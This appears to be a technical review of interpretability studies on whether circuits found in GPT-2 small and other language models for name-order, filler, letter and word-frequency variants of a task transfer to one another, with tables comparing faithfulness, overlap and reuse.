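A circuit found on variant A transfers to variant B if its score on B's prompts falls short of the score of B's own circuit by no more than a noise floor. To set the floor, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the gap between the two scores that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. For each pair of variants, they used the larger of the two floors. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the floors were between 0.03 and 0.10.

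They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gave seven pairs. In GPT-2 small, six pairs transferred in only one direction and one transferred in neither.

| A | B | A's circuit on B (B's own) | B's circuit on A (A's own) | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name first | Subject first | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.55 (0.59) | B to A |
| Correct name first | Passive | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.35 (0.59) | A to B |
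| Subject first | Passive | 0.85 (0.52) | 0.72 (0.85) | A to B |
| Ordinary, mixed order | Three names | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.68 (0.73) | B to A |
| Ordinary, mixed order | Filler | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.55 (0.73) | A to B |
| Three names | Filler | 0.72 (0.56) | 0.37 (0.56) | A to B |
| Ordinary, mixed order | Letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) | Neither |

Across three models and four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and 7 in neither. Rai and colleagues treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms. If transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

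The filler row matters most for Nainani and colleagues' claim, and it gives little reason to think that GPT-2 small uses a different mechanism on DoubleIO prompts. The filler circuit did worse than the ordinary circuit on both filler and ordinary prompts. It failed on ordinary prompts because it scored 0.55 there, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary circuit, but its score on filler prompts was almost the same, at 0.56.

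Some of the other shortfalls probably also reflect how well the search worked. The subject-first circuit outscored the circuits found for the mixed-order, passive, three-name and filler variants. The noise floor doesn't cover this variation, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but did not repeat the search.

When they measured each connection's effect by ablating it directly, which is slower than EAP-IG but more exact, the ordinary and filler circuits scored nearly the same on both kinds of prompt (between 0.92 and 0.95). With EAP-IG, each circuit also transferred to the other kind of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the filler circuit transferred, which is the reverse of the result in GPT-2 small.

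The letter prompts are a stronger case for a separate mechanism. Transfer between names and letters failed in both directions in all three models, and in GPT-2 small it also failed by a wide margin under direct ablation. Difficulty can't be the reason, since GPT-2 small was right on 99.8% of letter prompts. The three-step rule (list X, Y and X; drop X; output Y) also works on these prompts, yet they show the clearest sign of a second mechanism, while there is little sign of one in the prompts that break the rule.

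### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

The base circuit comes from prompts in both name orders and has high faithfulness. Rai and colleagues tested whether high faithfulness on mixed prompts shows that GPT-2 small handles them all in the same way. They mixed two tasks that the model clearly handles differently, IOI and sequence completion, in which the model has to continue a repeating list of names.

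| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The sequence circuit did worse on IOI than an empty circuit, but the mixed circuit was as faithful to each task as the circuit made for that task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 39% were shared with only the IOI circuit, 32% with only the sequence circuit and 27% with both. The mixed circuit was therefore largely the two circuits joined together, which could not be seen from its scores.

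This doesn't happen with every mixture. With a cruder scoring method, one mixed circuit in Llama-3.1-8B was faithful to arithmetic (0.71) but not to the other task (0.08). Still, it happens often enough that a high average score on varied prompts can't show that the model uses a single mechanism.

### One circuit per prompt

Franco and colleagues avoided averaging by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method needs only one ordinary run of the model. For each head that attends strongly to a word, it finds the signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to that word. It then repeats the search on the components that sent those signals. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 85 components and 154 connections.

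They traced prompts from 15 sentence templates in both name orders, keeping only those the model answered correctly, and grouped circuits that shared many signals. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by which name came first, with no clear division by wording. On the same task, the circuits of Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, formed many small groups that followed the wording.

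*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already described subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small, using one sentence and its reversed version. Franco and colleagues showed that these differences hold across many prompts and traced part of them to head 9.9, a Name Mover.

Many signals were the same in both name orders, but head 9.9 received very different ones. When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, which leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". This can't work when the correct name comes first, and the model relies instead on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. Heads 8.6 and 9.9 both belong to the base circuit, so a list of heads would show no difference between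 the two orders.

These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the GPT-2 small signals passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description. Franco and colleagues also didn't run one group's circuit on the other group's prompts. Rai and colleagues did, and they found that the subject-first circuit worked almost as well on the other order as that order's own circuit, but the other order's circuit failed badly on subject-first prompts. Direct ablation gave the same pattern. Name order therefore affects both which signals a circuit contains and how well it works, though one circuit can largely serve both orders.

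### Different circuits, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that structural differences between circuits are often a poor guide to what the model does. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target.

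They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that followed natural frequencies. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized because, in every model, two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands, although the difference in overlap was only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found in only one band helped mainly on that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. In all but the smallest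 model, connections shared by at least three conditions were enough to recover about 99% of the accuracy missing when only the connections common to all five were used.

Repeating the search on the same band produced much of the same variation. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches. Yet the circuits' accuracy on one another's test prompts differed by at most 2%. The model can route the same information along several paths, and the search selects only some of them, so small differences in the prompts can change which paths it selects.

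To check that their test could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that had to use two different methods. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to answer from a memorized table. In the six models where ablation confirmed that separate components carried out the two methods, connections specific to one method gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different methods shared 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same method shared 79%.

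One-way transfer may not be evidence of a second mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. They attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, not to a second mechanism. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of connections, so size can't explain their one-way results, but a weak search for circuits could also produce such results.

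Varying word frequency is a much milder change than those in the IOI studies, because it keeps the word order and the rule for finding the answer the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, but they varied only frequency there too. They also did not look for differences between word positions or between signals inside a component, the kinds of differences that Nainani and colleagues and Franco and colleagues found.

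### Two IOI circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits. They found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by optimizing which connections to keep, then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. They set all connections outside a circuit to zero and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

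| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with everything else off | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only this circuit off | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits, and the number of connections common to all of them fell as they found more. They also found a working circuit of three connections, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

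Nainani and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The last row of the table makes this doubtful. Circuit B can do the task alone, but with circuit A off, the model did no better than chance, even though 93% of circuit B's connections and nearly everything else were still on. The few connections the circuits share may be crucial, or the rest of the model may interfere.

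Setting connections to zero also puts the model in a state it never normally enters, so a search may find parts that do the task only in that state. If the circuits are always right on a task where GPT-2 small sometimes makes mistakes, they have the same problem that Zhang and colleagues found in the base circuit.

Even so, these circuits show that low overlap can't establish that a model uses different mechanisms on two kinds of prompt, since two searches on the same prompts can produce almost separate circuits. High overlap can't establish that the mechanisms are the same either, because the same heads can carry different signals. Rai and colleagues' results also suggest that overlap is weak evidence, since the median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Overlap needs to be compared with a baseline from repeated searches. In their study,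 circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. The ordinary and filler circuits in GPT-2 small had nearly as much, between 0.52 and 0.57, while the name and letter circuits had only 0.30.

### Transfer and reuse

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Study | What changed | How they found circuits | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
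| Nainani and colleagues | Repetition of the correct name | By hand, from a known circuit | Heads, and connections at each position |
| Rai and colleagues | Name order, wording, number of names, labels | Automatic scoring, top 5% | Faithfulness on each other's prompts |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | One trace per prompt | Signals between components |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Automatic pruning | Accuracy on each other's prompts |
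| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Optimization with an overlap penalty | Shared connections |

The most important distinction is between reuse and transfer. Researchers test for reuse by checking whether the same components affect the answer on a new kind of prompt. They test for transfer by ablating everything outside a circuit found on one kind of prompt and checking whether the circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour on another kind.

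A reuse test can find the same heads on different prompts even when the circuit doesn't match the model. This would happen if GPT-2 small used all its usual heads on DoubleIO prompts but also needed signals from the second "Mary" that the circuit leaves out.

The opposite can also happen, because a circuit fails Rai and colleagues' criterion only if it scores too low. Nainani and colleagues' base circuit outscored the circuit they built for DoubleIO prompts, so it would count as transferring to those prompts even though its score came from S2 Hacking.

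The results also depend on whether researchers test heads or connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the shared core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved than when they kept only the selected connections. A claim that two prompts share the same heads is therefore much weaker than a claim that they share the same connections. However, Miller and colleagues found the opposite effect when they tested the IOI circuit.

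Rai and colleagues' filler test also couldn't have detected the extra inputs that Nainani and colleagues reported. The altered prompt differs from the original only at the second "John", which comes after the second "Mary", so everything the model computes before the second "John" is identical in both prompts. Switching off a connection therefore leaves the signal from the second "Mary" in place. This rules out S2 Hacking, but it also prevents the search from detecting that signal, because EAP-IG scores connections by what differs between the two prompts. To find the signal, researchers would need an altered prompt that also replaces the second "Mary", and a search that treats each word position separately.
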